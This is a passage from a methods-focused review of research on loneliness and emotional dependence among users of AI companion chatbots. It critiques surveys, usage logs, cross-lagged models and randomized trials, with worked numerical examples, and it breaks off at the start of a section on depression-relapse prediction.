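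Signs of dependence are much rarer. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Such a low rate is hard to measure with an automated tool, because wrongly flagging 0.15% of users would produce the same figure even if nobody was attached.

Acting on individual alarms would be even harder. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are dependent, and a classifier finds them all but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,150 users, only 13% of whom would be dependent. A platform might accept this if it only suggests that flagged users take a break. The list would be a poor one for a clinician deciding whom to phone, and an obvious next step would be to ask the flagged people a few questions.

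### What people report and what logs record

Researchers have compared logs and self-reports more thoroughly for phones and other digital media. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry et al., 2021) combined studies that had measured use both ways. Reported use correlated with logged use at only 0.38. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated with logged use even more weakly, at about 0.25.

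The first figure supports using logs to measure time, but the second suggests that time is a poor way to find people with problems. Suppose researchers flag the 10% of users with the most logged use to find the 10% with the highest scores for problematic use. If both measures are normally distributed and correlate at 0.25, the researchers will find about 19% of that high-scoring group, compared with 10% if they chose users at random. Real usage data are skewed, so the exact figure would differ, but they would still miss most people with high scores.

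The logs could still be accurate, since the questionnaires ask about matters such as loss of control and conflict with family, which may have little to do with hours of use. The correlations also compare people with one another rather than tracking changes in each person's use. A doubling of one person's use could be a good indicator of trouble even if average hours are not.

For *The Relationship Between Online Vigilance and Affective Well-Being in Everyday Life*, Johannes, Meier and colleagues (2021) logged the phone use of 75 Android users for five days and sent them eight short questionnaires a day. They wanted to know whether being mentally tied to one's phone affects mood, including when people are only thinking about what is happening online. Participants felt somewhat worse when they were thinking about their online interactions, but whether the thoughts were pleasant or unpleasant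 mattered far more.

A person can have such thoughts while the phone is in a bag and the log records nothing. A log would also miss the thoughts of someone who spends a meeting wishing they could get back to their AI companion. Five days is too short to see dependence develop, but the study shows that participants can answer prompts while software records their use, and that the prompts can cover the time between uses.

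### Using a log to decide when to ask

Logs are good for detecting changes in use, such as a shift into the night or a steady increase over several weeks, but the same pattern can have several causes. The table gives invented examples.

| Pattern in one app's log | A harmless reason | A worrying reason | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats move from the afternoon to 2 a.m. | A new night shift | Can't sleep without the AI | What did you want from the chat? |
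| Daily time doubles in two weeks | A deadline at work | A growing need for comfort | How upset would you be without it tonight? |
| Six silent days, then three hours | A holiday | A failed attempt to quit | Did you try to keep yourself from opening it? |
| Use stops completely | Lost interest | Moved to another companion | Did you use any other AI today? |

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 35% of participants used assistants other than ChatGPT more than a few times a week, so OpenAI's log contained only part of their AI use. This is a problem for research on a single product. Software on participants' phones could record the time they spend in every app, but it usually can't read the conversations. Researchers may have to choose between a complete record of time and a detailed record of content from one service.

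An efficient design would use the log to trigger extra prompts. Software could measure each participant's usual amount and timing of use over the first two weeks, then send three questions whenever a day falls well outside that range. This would let researchers follow people for months without asking everyone five times a day. But in the invented example from the beginning, B chatted for 40 minutes a day throughout, even as the distress ratings rose from 1 to 6. The log would never have triggered a prompt for B, so everyone should also get a few questions at random times, including on days when they don't chat.

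Researchers could then test whether the prompts add useful information by predicting the results of the monthly clinical interviews, first from the log alone and then from the log and the prompts together. If the prompts didn't help identify more cases or identify them earlier, a platform could rely on the log without interrupting its users. Researchers can't use the weekly dependence scores from the MIT and OpenAI trial for this test, because those scores are also self-reports and the trial had no interviews to check them against.

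## Following companion users and the public with surveys months apart

In the British and American trials, which each lasted about a month, the researchers chose the chatbot and set a minimum amount of use. Most of the evidence on people who choose their own chatbot and use it for a year comes from surveys. One research group has surveyed Character.AI users, and another has surveyed the general public in four countries.

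### Three measures of companionship

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. They measured companionship in three ways, with very different results:

- 11.8% chose it as their main reason for using chatbots, from a list that also included productivity, entertainment and curiosity.
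- 51% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when they described the relationship in a few keywords.
- 92.9% of those who shared their chats had at least one companion-like conversation.

Someone who mainly wants entertainment can also think of a character as a friend, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that people hide their need for company or fail to notice it. The first question allowed only one answer, but 41.4% of participants described relationships that fitted more than one category.

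The keyword question also suggested possible answers. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), shows that the question gave friend, system, partner and tool as examples. Two of these count as companionship, so some of the 51% may simply have picked one.

The 92.9% is the least reliable of the three figures. It comes from a small group, 244 people in the first version of the paper and 237 (21% of the sample) in the journal version. They had to install a browser extension, and they chose which conversations to share. The 237 donated 4,664 sessions, or about 20 each, so the criterion of at least one companion-like session is easy to meet. If the language model that sorted the sessions had wrongly labelled 5% of them as companionship, 64% of people with 20 sessions would have had at least one mislabelled session.

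The 92.9% figure also conflicts with another in the same paper, that 47.8% of users who hadn't named companionship as their main reason had a companion-like conversation. For both figures to hold for the same donors, at least 86% of them would have had to name companionship. In the full sample only 11.8% did, and they were no more likely than others to donate. Perhaps the 92.9% describes only the donors who had named companionship. In that case, the share among all donors would be about 53%, close to the result from the keywords.

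A widely repeated claim about the content of the chats has a similar problem. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that more than 80% of the donated sessions revolved around emotional and social support. The paper says this too, but its percentages for all six conversation topics correspond to whole numbers of people out of 244 (80.33% is 196 people). This would be very unlikely if they were percentages of the 4,363 sessions. The figure probably means that about 80% of donors had at least one such conversation, which is a much weaker finding.

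Some of those conversations were probably fiction. In one of the supplement's examples of emotional support, a user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict. A person can write that scene without needing comfort, so chat records don't reliably show what users leave out of self-reports.

About four in five of the people who described their chatbot as some kind of companion had given a main reason other than companionship for using it. A study of dependence that recruited only people who said they came for companionship would miss them.

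### The same questions a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published a follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, in September 2026. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users at baseline and 439 of them again after an average of 12 months (standard deviation 88 days).

By follow-up, 108 of the 439 people had stopped, though the paper describes them in one place as having given up Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. The difference matters because someone who has moved to Replika still needs a companion. The researchers set these people's engagement at follow-up to zero, then repeated the analysis without them and got similar results.

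The researchers measured engagement by companionship use, self-disclosure (how comfortable people were sharing personal matters) and interaction intensity. The intensity scale combined time spent chatting with statements about how much the chatbots mattered. Two of the statements come close to describing dependence: feeling out of touch after not chatting for a while, and being sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. At baseline, the average answer to the second was 4.97 out of 7, so scores had room to rise or fall. But the published results combine all seven items on the scale into one score, so they can't show whether anyone's dependence rose.

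People who used chatbots more intensively at baseline later used them more for companionship and disclosed more. Each standard deviation of intensity was also associated with about twice the odds of still using them. Among the 331 who continued, the number describing a companion-like relationship rose from 173 to 217. At least 44 people therefore began describing their relationship this way during the year, but the surveys can't show when.

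The table gives the results for well-being, measured with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. All numbers are in standard deviations.

| Engagement measure | Baseline engagement → later engagement | Later engagement → later well-being | Indirect association | Later engagement → time with people in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
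| Companionship (from keywords) | 0.28 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Self-disclosure | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.15 |

The indirect association is the product of the two columns before it. For intensity, it is 0.42 × −0.08 ≈ −0.03, so someone whose baseline intensity was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later by this route, or roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. All three indirect associations were statistically significant, two of them narrowly, but a version based on people's stated main use was not. Baseline engagement had no significant direct association with later well-being.

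Zhang and colleagues also propose the explanation that people who engage more with chatbots spend less time with others, which lowers their well-being. Time in person was associated with higher well-being (about 0.15), so multiplying this by the last column gives another indirect association of about −0.02. After the researchers accounted for time in person, the remaining association between engagement and well-being was no longer significant, but it was already small, so a slight reduction was enough to make it nonsignificant.

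In the first survey, by contrast, more intensive users reported higher well-being, although people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than the rest. The analyses differ because only the follow-up could adjust for earlier well-being. The intensity scale also includes pride in using chatbots, which may be easier to feel when life is going well. Either way, a high intensity score alone doesn't reliably indicate that someone is in trouble.

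### What two surveys can't put in order

Suppose that in January, users D and E both chat with an AI companion for half an hour a day, see friends often and feel fine. In March, D starts chatting for two hours a day. By June, D is turning down invitations, and by September D feels miserable. E goes through a breakup in March and feels miserable at once. By June, E has stopped seeing friends, and in September E starts chatting for two hours a day to fill the long evenings.

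The following January, D and E give identical answers again. Both chat a lot, see few people and feel bad. D's chatting came first and may have caused the rest, while E's came last. Adjusting for their baseline answers doesn't distinguish them, because those were the same too.

The indirect associations in the follow-up depend on a link between engagement and well-being, both measured in the same survey, so they would also appear if people became unhappy during the year and then turned to chatbots. The evidence on in-person contact is weaker still, because the baseline survey didn't ask about it. Displacement means that people see others less than they used to, which a single measurement can't show. Some participants may always have spent most of their time alone.

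Zhang and colleagues tried to find out whether unobserved changes between the surveys could overturn their results. They estimated each person's engagement at an unknown point during the year as a weighted average of the two measured values, plus random noise:

*X*(between) = *w* × *X*(baseline) + (1 − *w*) × *X*(follow-up) + noise

They then found that these simulated values were still associated with lower well-being at follow-up, though the association weakened as baseline received more weight. But an average of two measurements contains no new information about what happened between them. If someone chatted for 30 minutes a day in both surveys, the formula estimates around 30 minutes a day for the whole period, even if they talked to a character for five hours every night in March. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation can't replace more frequent measurement and recommend three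 or more surveys, experience sampling or continuous logs.

Like the ChatGPT trial, the study started too late to cover many participants' first weeks of use. Half of the participants had used Character.AI for more than a year at baseline, and only 16% for less than three months.

### Four surveys of the general public

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. The following details come from Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys and another 466 completed three. In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months. Social use included seeking company and asking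 for advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported social use in each survey, and average use didn't change significantly over the year.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

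In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests this is because people's general sense of connection is more stable. A few months of chatting might make someone feel more isolated without changing how they see their whole social life. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

### How a cross-lagged model separates the two directions

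Researchers often analyse repeated surveys like these with a cross-lagged panel model. In its simplest form, it uses two surveys and two equations:

loneliness₂ = *a* × loneliness₁ + *b* × chatbot use₁ + remainder

chatbot use₂ = *c* × chatbot use₁ + *d* × loneliness₁ + remainder

The value of *b* is positive if, among people who are equally lonely in January, those who talk to a chatbot tend to be lonelier in May than those who don't. The value of *d* is positive if, among people who use chatbots equally in January, the lonelier ones tend to use them more in May. Both can be positive at once, in which case loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other.

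The model's main advantage over a single survey is that *a* and *c* account for where people started. If lonely people stay lonely and keep chatting, loneliness and chatting will be strongly correlated in every survey, but *b* and *d* can still be zero. These coefficients show cause and effect only if several assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the model leaves out nothing that affects both chatbot use now and loneliness later. Someone who is becoming depressed may start chatting in January and withdraw from friends by May, which would make *b* positive even if the chats were harmless. Folk and Dunn accounted for some outside causes by asking about events such as moving house, breakups and becoming a parent. They found no sign that such events led people to use chatbots more.

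Another assumption is that the surveys measure loneliness accurately. Suppose two people both choose 4 for isolation in January, but one is lonelier and chats more because of it. The model treats them as equally lonely, so when the lonelier one scores higher in May, the model attributes the difference to the chatbot. A longer questionnaire would reduce this problem, and the effect of chatbot use did disappear with the broader measure. That result is consistent with both Dunn's explanation and measurement error.

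The basic model also compares people with each other. As *Longitudinal relationship between posttraumatic cognitions and internalising symptoms in children and adolescents* explains, its cross-lagged coefficient describes whether people who score higher than others on one thing later move up the ranking on another. Dunn, however, describes the finding as what happens when people *become* lonelier. To support a claim about change within a person, researchers have to extend the model to separate each person's usual level from their departures from it. Even then, four surveys provide only four departures per person.

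The last assumption concerns timing. The coefficients describe effects over the interval between surveys, and *Using Instrumental Variables to Measure Causation over Time in Cross-Lagged Panel Models* notes that these effects typically fade as the interval gets longer. Suppose a week of heavy chatting makes someone lonelier, and the effect shrinks to 70% of its size with each further week. After four weeks, 24% is left (0.7⁴). After 17 weeks, or about four months, 0.2% is left. A model fitted to surveys that far apart would show almost no effect of that week, even though the effect was real.

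Researchers have little guidance on how far apart to space their surveys, according to *Is the Effect of Environmental Attitudes on Behavior Driven Solely by Unobserved Heterogeneity?*, which used yearly data. It argues that if an effect takes days or weeks, comparing two things measured at the same time may make more sense than assuming a delay of a year. This partly supports how Zhang and colleagues analysed engagement and well-being, but such a comparison can't show which came first.

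Asking about the past four months, as Folk and Dunn did, also makes it hard to establish the order of events. If one survey covers January to April and the next covers May to August, chatting reported in the first could come anywhere from a day before the isolation reported in the second (30 April and 1 May) to almost eight months before it. When both are reported in the same survey, the model can't establish which came first.

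### A three-week spiral

In an invented example, User F shares a flat with a close friend, who goes away for three weeks. F gets lonely and starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings. As F chats more, F calls other people less, which makes the evenings even lonelier. Then the friend comes back and things return to normal.

| Time | Chat per day | Loneliness (0–10) | Upset if unable to reach the AI (0–10) |
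|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 20 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| Weeks 1–5 | 20 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| Week 6 | 60 minutes | 5 | 4 |
| Week 7 | 120 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| Week 8 | 180 minutes | 8 | 8 |
| Weeks 9–17 | 20 minutes | 3 | 1 |
| Second survey, end of week 17 | 20 minutes | 3 | 1 |

If both surveys ask about the present or the past week, F gives the same answers both times. In a cross-lagged model, F would look the same as someone to whom nothing happened. If the three-week spiral starts at a random time, the chance that a survey falls within it is about 18% when surveys are 17 weeks apart and about 6% when they are yearly.

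If the survey asked about the past four months, F's answers might show a small change. With perfect memory and correct averaging, F would report loneliness of 3.6 instead of 3, and 38 minutes of chatting a day instead of 20. But people don't remember that well, and on a scale with a few broad answers F might choose the same one as before. Even if both answers rose, they would rise in the same survey, so it would still be unclear whether loneliness or chatting increased first.

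Researchers could have detected the rising distress with one question a week, which would have produced ratings of 4, 6 and 8. Five prompts a day would give 105 chances to answer over those three weeks, enough to see whether lonely afternoons came before or after long chats. So researchers may not need very frequent prompts to notice that something is wrong, but they probably do need them to work out what is causing it.

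It's also debatable whether missing F matters. F recovered without help, and a clinician might not call three bad weeks dependence. If the friend hadn't come back and F had stayed at 8, the next survey would have caught it nine weeks later. If lasting dependence begins at a random time, surveys four months apart detect it about two months late on average, and yearly surveys about six months late. That is too late for an early warning but good enough for estimating how many people become and stay dependent.

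Nobody knows how quickly dependence usually develops or how long it lasts, so it's hard to say which of these cases is typical. At least some episodes end. In the supplement to the Character.AI study, one user described a past "unhealthy addiction" to the chatbots, which included avoiding responsibilities and obsessively refreshing the page during outages. Another said they chatted much more when they were new to it. A survey that asked only about the present would have missed both users' earlier behavior.

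### What surveys do better

Surveys can pick up some of these episodes afterwards. A follow-up could ask whether, since the last survey, there had been a period of a week or more when going without the AI would have been hard, and roughly when it started. User F could probably answer yes, even if the date were off by weeks. Neither research group asked this, though answering would have taken participants a few seconds.

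Surveys also take little of people's time. The first Character.AI survey took about ten minutes, so four like it would take about 40 minutes a year. Answering five one-minute prompts a day would take about 30 hours a year. Few people would agree to this, and those who did might not be typical.

Because surveys are easy to complete, researchers can recruit large samples that include people who don't use companions yet. Around 600 of Folk and Dunn's participants used chatbots socially at any given time. If 5% of such users became dependent within a year (the invented rate used earlier), the sample would contain about 30 cases, whereas researchers would need to run six typical ten-day experience sampling studies of users to find one case. The panel could also include people who start using chatbots partway through the year, and the earlier surveys would show how lonely they were beforehand.

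Long follow-up also matters for measuring outcomes. Dunn points out that people often feel good and connected right after talking to a chatbot, which is also the easiest time to survey them. Ratings taken around chats can look positive whatever happens over the following months, as in the British trial.

Researchers could combine the two methods by adding short periods of prompts to a long panel. Everyone would answer a survey every four months and, in between, one question a week about how upset they would be without the AI. Anyone whose answers rose for two weeks in a row would get several prompts a day for the next two weeks. So would a random sample of people whose answers hadn't changed, for comparison. User F would have qualified at the end of week 7, before their worst week.

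## Daily chatbot experiments with comparison groups

Unlike surveys taken months apart, experiments can establish whether chatting makes people lonelier or lonelier people chat more, because the researchers decide who chats. Several teams have asked people to talk to an AI regularly for five days to five weeks, measured them repeatedly, and compared them with people doing something else. Some teams were mainly interested in loneliness or people's social lives, and others in how people's views of AI changed. Two teams measured dependence, and neither found that the chats increased it.

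### Relief after every chat

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had 314 people chat for 15 minutes a day for a week with Jessie, a friendly GPT-4 chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants answered three questions about loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after each chat. A control group of 362 people answered the same questions once a day and did nothing else.

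Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before the chats to 30.7 after them, a small but very consistent effect (0.20 standard deviations). The drop was significant on all seven days and largest on the first.

Answering the same questions twice within 20 minutes might make people change their answers, so De Freitas and colleagues also compared three chatbots in a single session. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with an assistant that avoided emotional replies. It didn't change significantly with a third chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three groups answered the questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain the drop with Jessie. But spending 15 minutes with the third chatbot might have annoyed people, which would make Jessie look better by comparison.

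Relief after a chat doesn't show that people became less lonely in general. In the week-long experiment, the chatters' loneliness declined by 0.92 points a day, but the control group's declined by 1.42 points a day without any chatbot, or about 8.5 points from the first day to the last. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the control group's loneliness may have declined because people experienced the daily check-ins as caring.

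A lasting benefit would show most clearly in the ratings before each chat, but the main analysis compared the control group only with the ratings after chats. The published figures still allow a rough comparison. After chatting, participants were about 5 points less lonely than the controls, which puts the controls' average for the week at about 36. The chatters averaged 36.6 before their chats, so they seem to have been about as lonely at that point as people who had no chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the journal version, includes this experiment as Study 3, and its abstract likewise describes the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness".

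### Why the relief may not add up

The table shows invented loneliness ratings (0–10) for User G, who chats with an AI every evening.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After the chat | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every chat makes G feel 2 points less lonely, but G is as lonely before Sunday's chat as before Monday's. The first six chats lower G's loneliness ratings by a total of 12 points, and the ratings rise by the same amount between chats. A lasting gain would require the ratings to rise less between chats than they fall during them.

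This happens if the relief wears off within a day. If it halves every three hours, for example, 2 points of relief shrink to less than 0.01 after 24 hours. Similarly, someone can get real relief from a painkiller every evening and still wake up with the same back pain.

The result of a survey would therefore depend on its timing. G's loneliness would seem to have fallen from 6 to 4 over the week if G filled in the survey right after Sunday's chat, but would seem unchanged if G filled it in just before. Ratings before and after each chat avoid this mistake, but they don't show when the relief ends. Prompts at random times of day could show whether it lasts an hour or until bedtime.

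G isn't necessarily dependent on the AI. To find out, researchers would have to ask what happens on evenings when G can't chat.

### A chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who ran the year-long survey in four countries, were also part of a team that looked for a lasting gain directly. In the University of British Columbia (UBC) trial that Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 first-semester students did one of three tasks every day for two weeks:

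- texting with Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend
- texting with another first-year student, chosen at random
- writing a one-sentence journal entry

The students completed a short survey every day and a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no better than journalling for loneliness. But students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journalling, so, like User G, they had some short-term relief without a lasting gain.

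Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with. This left little room for improvement, but it can't fully explain Sam's result, because the students who texted each other had just as little room and did improve.

It's less clear why texting a person worked better. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, and the researchers suspect that people also need a chance to give support. However, the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and could meet again on campus. A third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Their advantage may have come partly from gaining a potential friend, which a chatbot couldn't offer.

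The comparison with the journal is more useful for judging the AI's own effect, but it is also imperfect because students exchanged eight to ten messages a day with Sam, which takes longer than writing a journal sentence. If Sam had reduced loneliness more than the journal did, the extra time might have been the reason.

### Replika and word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Participants filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and 155 completed the trial. Replika had no significant effect on their loneliness, their social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships.

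The surveys in the middle of the trial found one difference between the groups. Replika users expressed a stronger desire for social connection than the word-game players on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. A trial with surveys only at the start and end would have missed this.

Guingrich and Graziano interpret the difference as a greater wish to connect with other people. But they asked participants whether they wanted support, company or someone to talk to "right now", and a Replika user could have been thinking of Replika. The difference may also be due to chance. The researchers made 18 comparisons between the groups, with three measures at four surveys and two measures at three. Two of the comparisons were significant, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance.

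Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up question said they had continued for at least a few days, compared with 14 of the 65 Replika users. Twenty-six people were still playing then, and six were still chatting. These figures are more informative than attendance during the trial, when both groups did their task on 6.6 days a week and earned bonuses for doing so.

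The word games were therefore more habit-forming than Replika. In the UBC trial, students could keep using their chat rooms for a week afterwards. Metko reports in a summary for the newsletter BrainPost that continued contact was more than twice as common with a human partner as with Sam. The journal writers were the least likely to continue. How habit-forming a chatbot appears may therefore depend on the activity it is compared with.

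A habit isn't the same as dependence, however. The six people still using Replika are more interesting for a study of dependence than the 26 still playing, because a few of the six might have come to need it. Researchers can't tell this from the number who continued. They would have to ask those six how upset they would be if Replika shut down.

### Two experiments that measured dependence

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, asked 52 students in Singapore to talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes on each of five evenings, and to write a journal on another five. The researchers randomized which task came first and left a weekend between the two. After each five-evening task, the students answered 11 questions about dependence on generative AI, scored from 1 to 5.

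Dependence averaged 2.66 after the chats and 2.61 after the journalling, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*d* = 0.11, *p* = .42). The researchers didn't measure dependence before the first task, so they could compare the two weeks with each other but couldn't tell whether dependence had risen from its starting level.

Having everyone do both tasks works well for effects that fade quickly, because each person serves as their own comparison. It works badly for lasting effects. Suppose that five evenings of chatting raised dependence by 0.2 points and that the increase persisted. The 27 students who chatted first would still have had it a week later, after journalling, so their two scores would be the same. Only the 25 who journalled first would show a difference, and the average for the whole group would be

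0.2 × 25/52 ≈ 0.10

So the design would hide half of the effect. The published 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.18 points. If any increase persisted fully, the upper end would correspond to a true rise of about 0.37 points (0.18 × 52/25), which would be considerable after less than half an hour of chatting. The questions were also about generative AI in general, which students may depend on for coursework, and five short chats would hardly change that dependence.

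*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week Microsoft experiment, is better suited to detecting a lasting change. It compared daily emotional use of an assigned AI with AI use as usual. The researchers surveyed 89 people in the assigned-AI group and 60 in the usual-use group at the start and then weekly for five weeks. The table shows how much the average scores changed from the first survey to the last.

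| Measure | Active group | AI as usual | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | +61% | +28% | +33 (significant) |
| Dependence overall | +9% | +10% | −1 (not significant) |
| Withdrawal, one part of dependence | +18% | +16% | +2 (not significant) |

These are percentages of the starting score, so they can make changes look larger than they were. A move from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a 100% rise. By the end, 36 of the 89 people in the active group agreed that they felt attached to their AI.

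The withdrawal row shows discomfort when the AI isn't available. This discomfort rose by a statistically significant amount in the active group, but it rose almost as much among people who hadn't changed how they used AI. Without this second group, the researchers might have concluded that five weeks of emotional chats had begun to make people dependent.

Attachment grew while dependence hardly differed between the groups, which supports measuring the two separately. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on dependence. The 95% interval for the overall difference runs from about −12 to +10 percentage points.

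### What a comparison group adds

Experience sampling shows that a person's feelings changed, and often when, but repeated answers from chatbot users alone can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A comparison group provides an estimate. If both groups start out similar, researchers can subtract one group's change from the other's:

effect of the chats = change with chats − change without chats

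The Microsoft researchers used this calculation, which statisticians call difference-in-differences. It removes several other influences, as long as they affect both groups equally.

The time of year can affect students' emotions during a study. Students in their first semester may become less lonely as they make friends, or more stressed as exams approach. In a chatbot study that started in September without a comparison group, researchers could mistake either trend for an effect of the AI. In the UBC trial, all three groups were going through the same semester.

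The routine itself can also have an effect, since setting aside ten minutes for oneself every day might be good for people whatever they do with the time. Guingrich and Graziano's comparison group, which played word games, controls for this better than a group with no task would.

Being studied can also affect loneliness ratings. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the controls had neither a chatbot nor a new activity, yet their loneliness ratings fell throughout the week. To remove this effect from the comparison, researchers need to ask both groups the same questions equally often. De Freitas and colleagues questioned the chatbot users twice a day and the controls once, so their comparison removes it only in part.

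A comparison group can also help researchers interpret correlations. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52). Word-game players showed a similar but weaker link (0.33), which a relationship with the game can't explain. Some people may give higher ratings to everything. The difference between the two correlations is a better indication of the chatbot's specific effect, but with fewer than 80 people in each group, it could also be due to chance.

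The choice of comparison can change the result considerably. In another single-session experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that 15 minutes with a chatbot lowered loneliness by 6.8 points. This was 11.7 points better than sitting alone doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but only 3.7 points better than watching YouTube and about the same as chatting with another person. A claim that a chatbot helps therefore needs to state what it was compared with. For dependence, the most useful comparison is probably whatever the person would otherwise do for comfort, which differs from person to person.

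Comparison groups can't remove the effect of expectations, because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot or writing in a journal. Someone who expects an AI friend to help may report feeling better for that reason. The British trial reduced this problem because every participant used a chatbot and only its warmth varied.

### Assigned chats and chosen companions

The most serious objection to these experiments is that participants chatted because researchers asked them to. People who become dependent on a companion have usually chosen it, often because they lacked something else, and can talk to it for as long as they like. A person who chats with Sam for a study and then goes out with friends may have little in common with dependent users. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people in a preliminary study which technologies they used to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned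 an AI companion.

The experiments were also short. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes companion relationships as going through stages similar to those of human relationships, in which reliance can gradually deepen. A two-week trial might end before the later stages begin.

By a rough calculation, these experiments could have observed very little dependence. If about a third of the UBC students were assigned to Sam, the chatbot groups in the five experiments add up to around 1,240 person-weeks of use, or 24 person-years. If 5% of users became dependent each year, the hypothetical rate used earlier, we would expect about one case across all five experiments. The rate could be higher in the first weeks with a new companion, or lower among people who never wanted one.

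Recruiting people who already use companions doesn't fully solve the problem. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, 110 users of Replika or Character.AI talked to a plain chatbot once a week for up to four weeks and rated it on the same seven-point scales as their own companion. In the second week, they rated their attachment to the new chatbot 0.79 points lower than their attachment to their own companion. By the fourth week, the gap was 0.24 points and no longer significant. But throughout the study, they expected losing the new chatbot to trouble them less than losing their own companion, by 0.64 to 0.73 points.

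The study had no group that gave ratings without chatting, and only 84 people remained in the fourth week, so the rise in attachment might partly reflect who stayed. The lasting gap in expected distress is more credible, because people who disliked the chatbot were presumably more likely to leave, and their leaving would have narrowed the gap. Even people open to AI companionship apparently don't come to need a researcher's chatbot within four short sessions.

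Not everyone who becomes dependent was looking for a companion. If emotional reliance often begins by accident, as *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues, then people who are asked to try a chatbot may be a reasonable model for how it starts. More than half of the active group in the Microsoft experiment had used AI less than once a week before it began. One participant wrote about ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." An assigned chatbot can evidently matter a great deal to an individual, even when the group's average dependence doesn't change.

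The objection therefore holds for strong dependence. These experiments can't show how often it develops in people who seek out a companion, so "no rise in dependency" after five evenings with ChatGPT shouldn't reassure anyone about those people. The experiments provide good evidence about briefer effects, such as relief after a chat, and some evidence that light use for a few weeks doesn't make most people dependent.

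Researchers could combine random assignment with free choice by recruiting people who are about to download a companion app. A randomly chosen half would start immediately and the other half four weeks later, and everyone would get the same daily prompts from the beginning. Everyone in both groups would have wanted a companion, and the prompts would cover the first days of use, which most studies miss. But some people in the second group wouldn't wait. Others might want the app more because they couldn't have it yet, which would raise their ratings of distress and of the urge to use it, and make the app look less harmful than it is.

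## Early warning of depression relapse as a test of detecting onset

No study of AI companions has tested whether experience sampling can predict that a particular person is about to become dependent. The closest test comes from depression research. Over the past decade, mainly in the Netherlands, researchers have asked people who had recovered from depression to answer several prompts a day while they came off antidepressants. They checked whether the answers changed before any relapse.

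These people are useful to study because so many of them relapse within months. In *Transitions in depression*, Smit, Snippe and colleagues (2022) followed 56 of them for six months, and 33 had a meaningful return of symptoms. At the invented rate of 5% a year used earlier, one or two of 56 AI users would become dependent in the same time.

Smit and colleagues also defined relapse carefully. A person's score on a weekly depression questionnaire had to rise by at least 8.5 points, which is more than measurement error would usually produce. The rise had to last three weeks, or lead the person to start treatment or interrupt the tapering. Three raters also read the person's comments and interviews and had to agree that the change had made a real difference to daily life.

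### Slower recovery before a relapse

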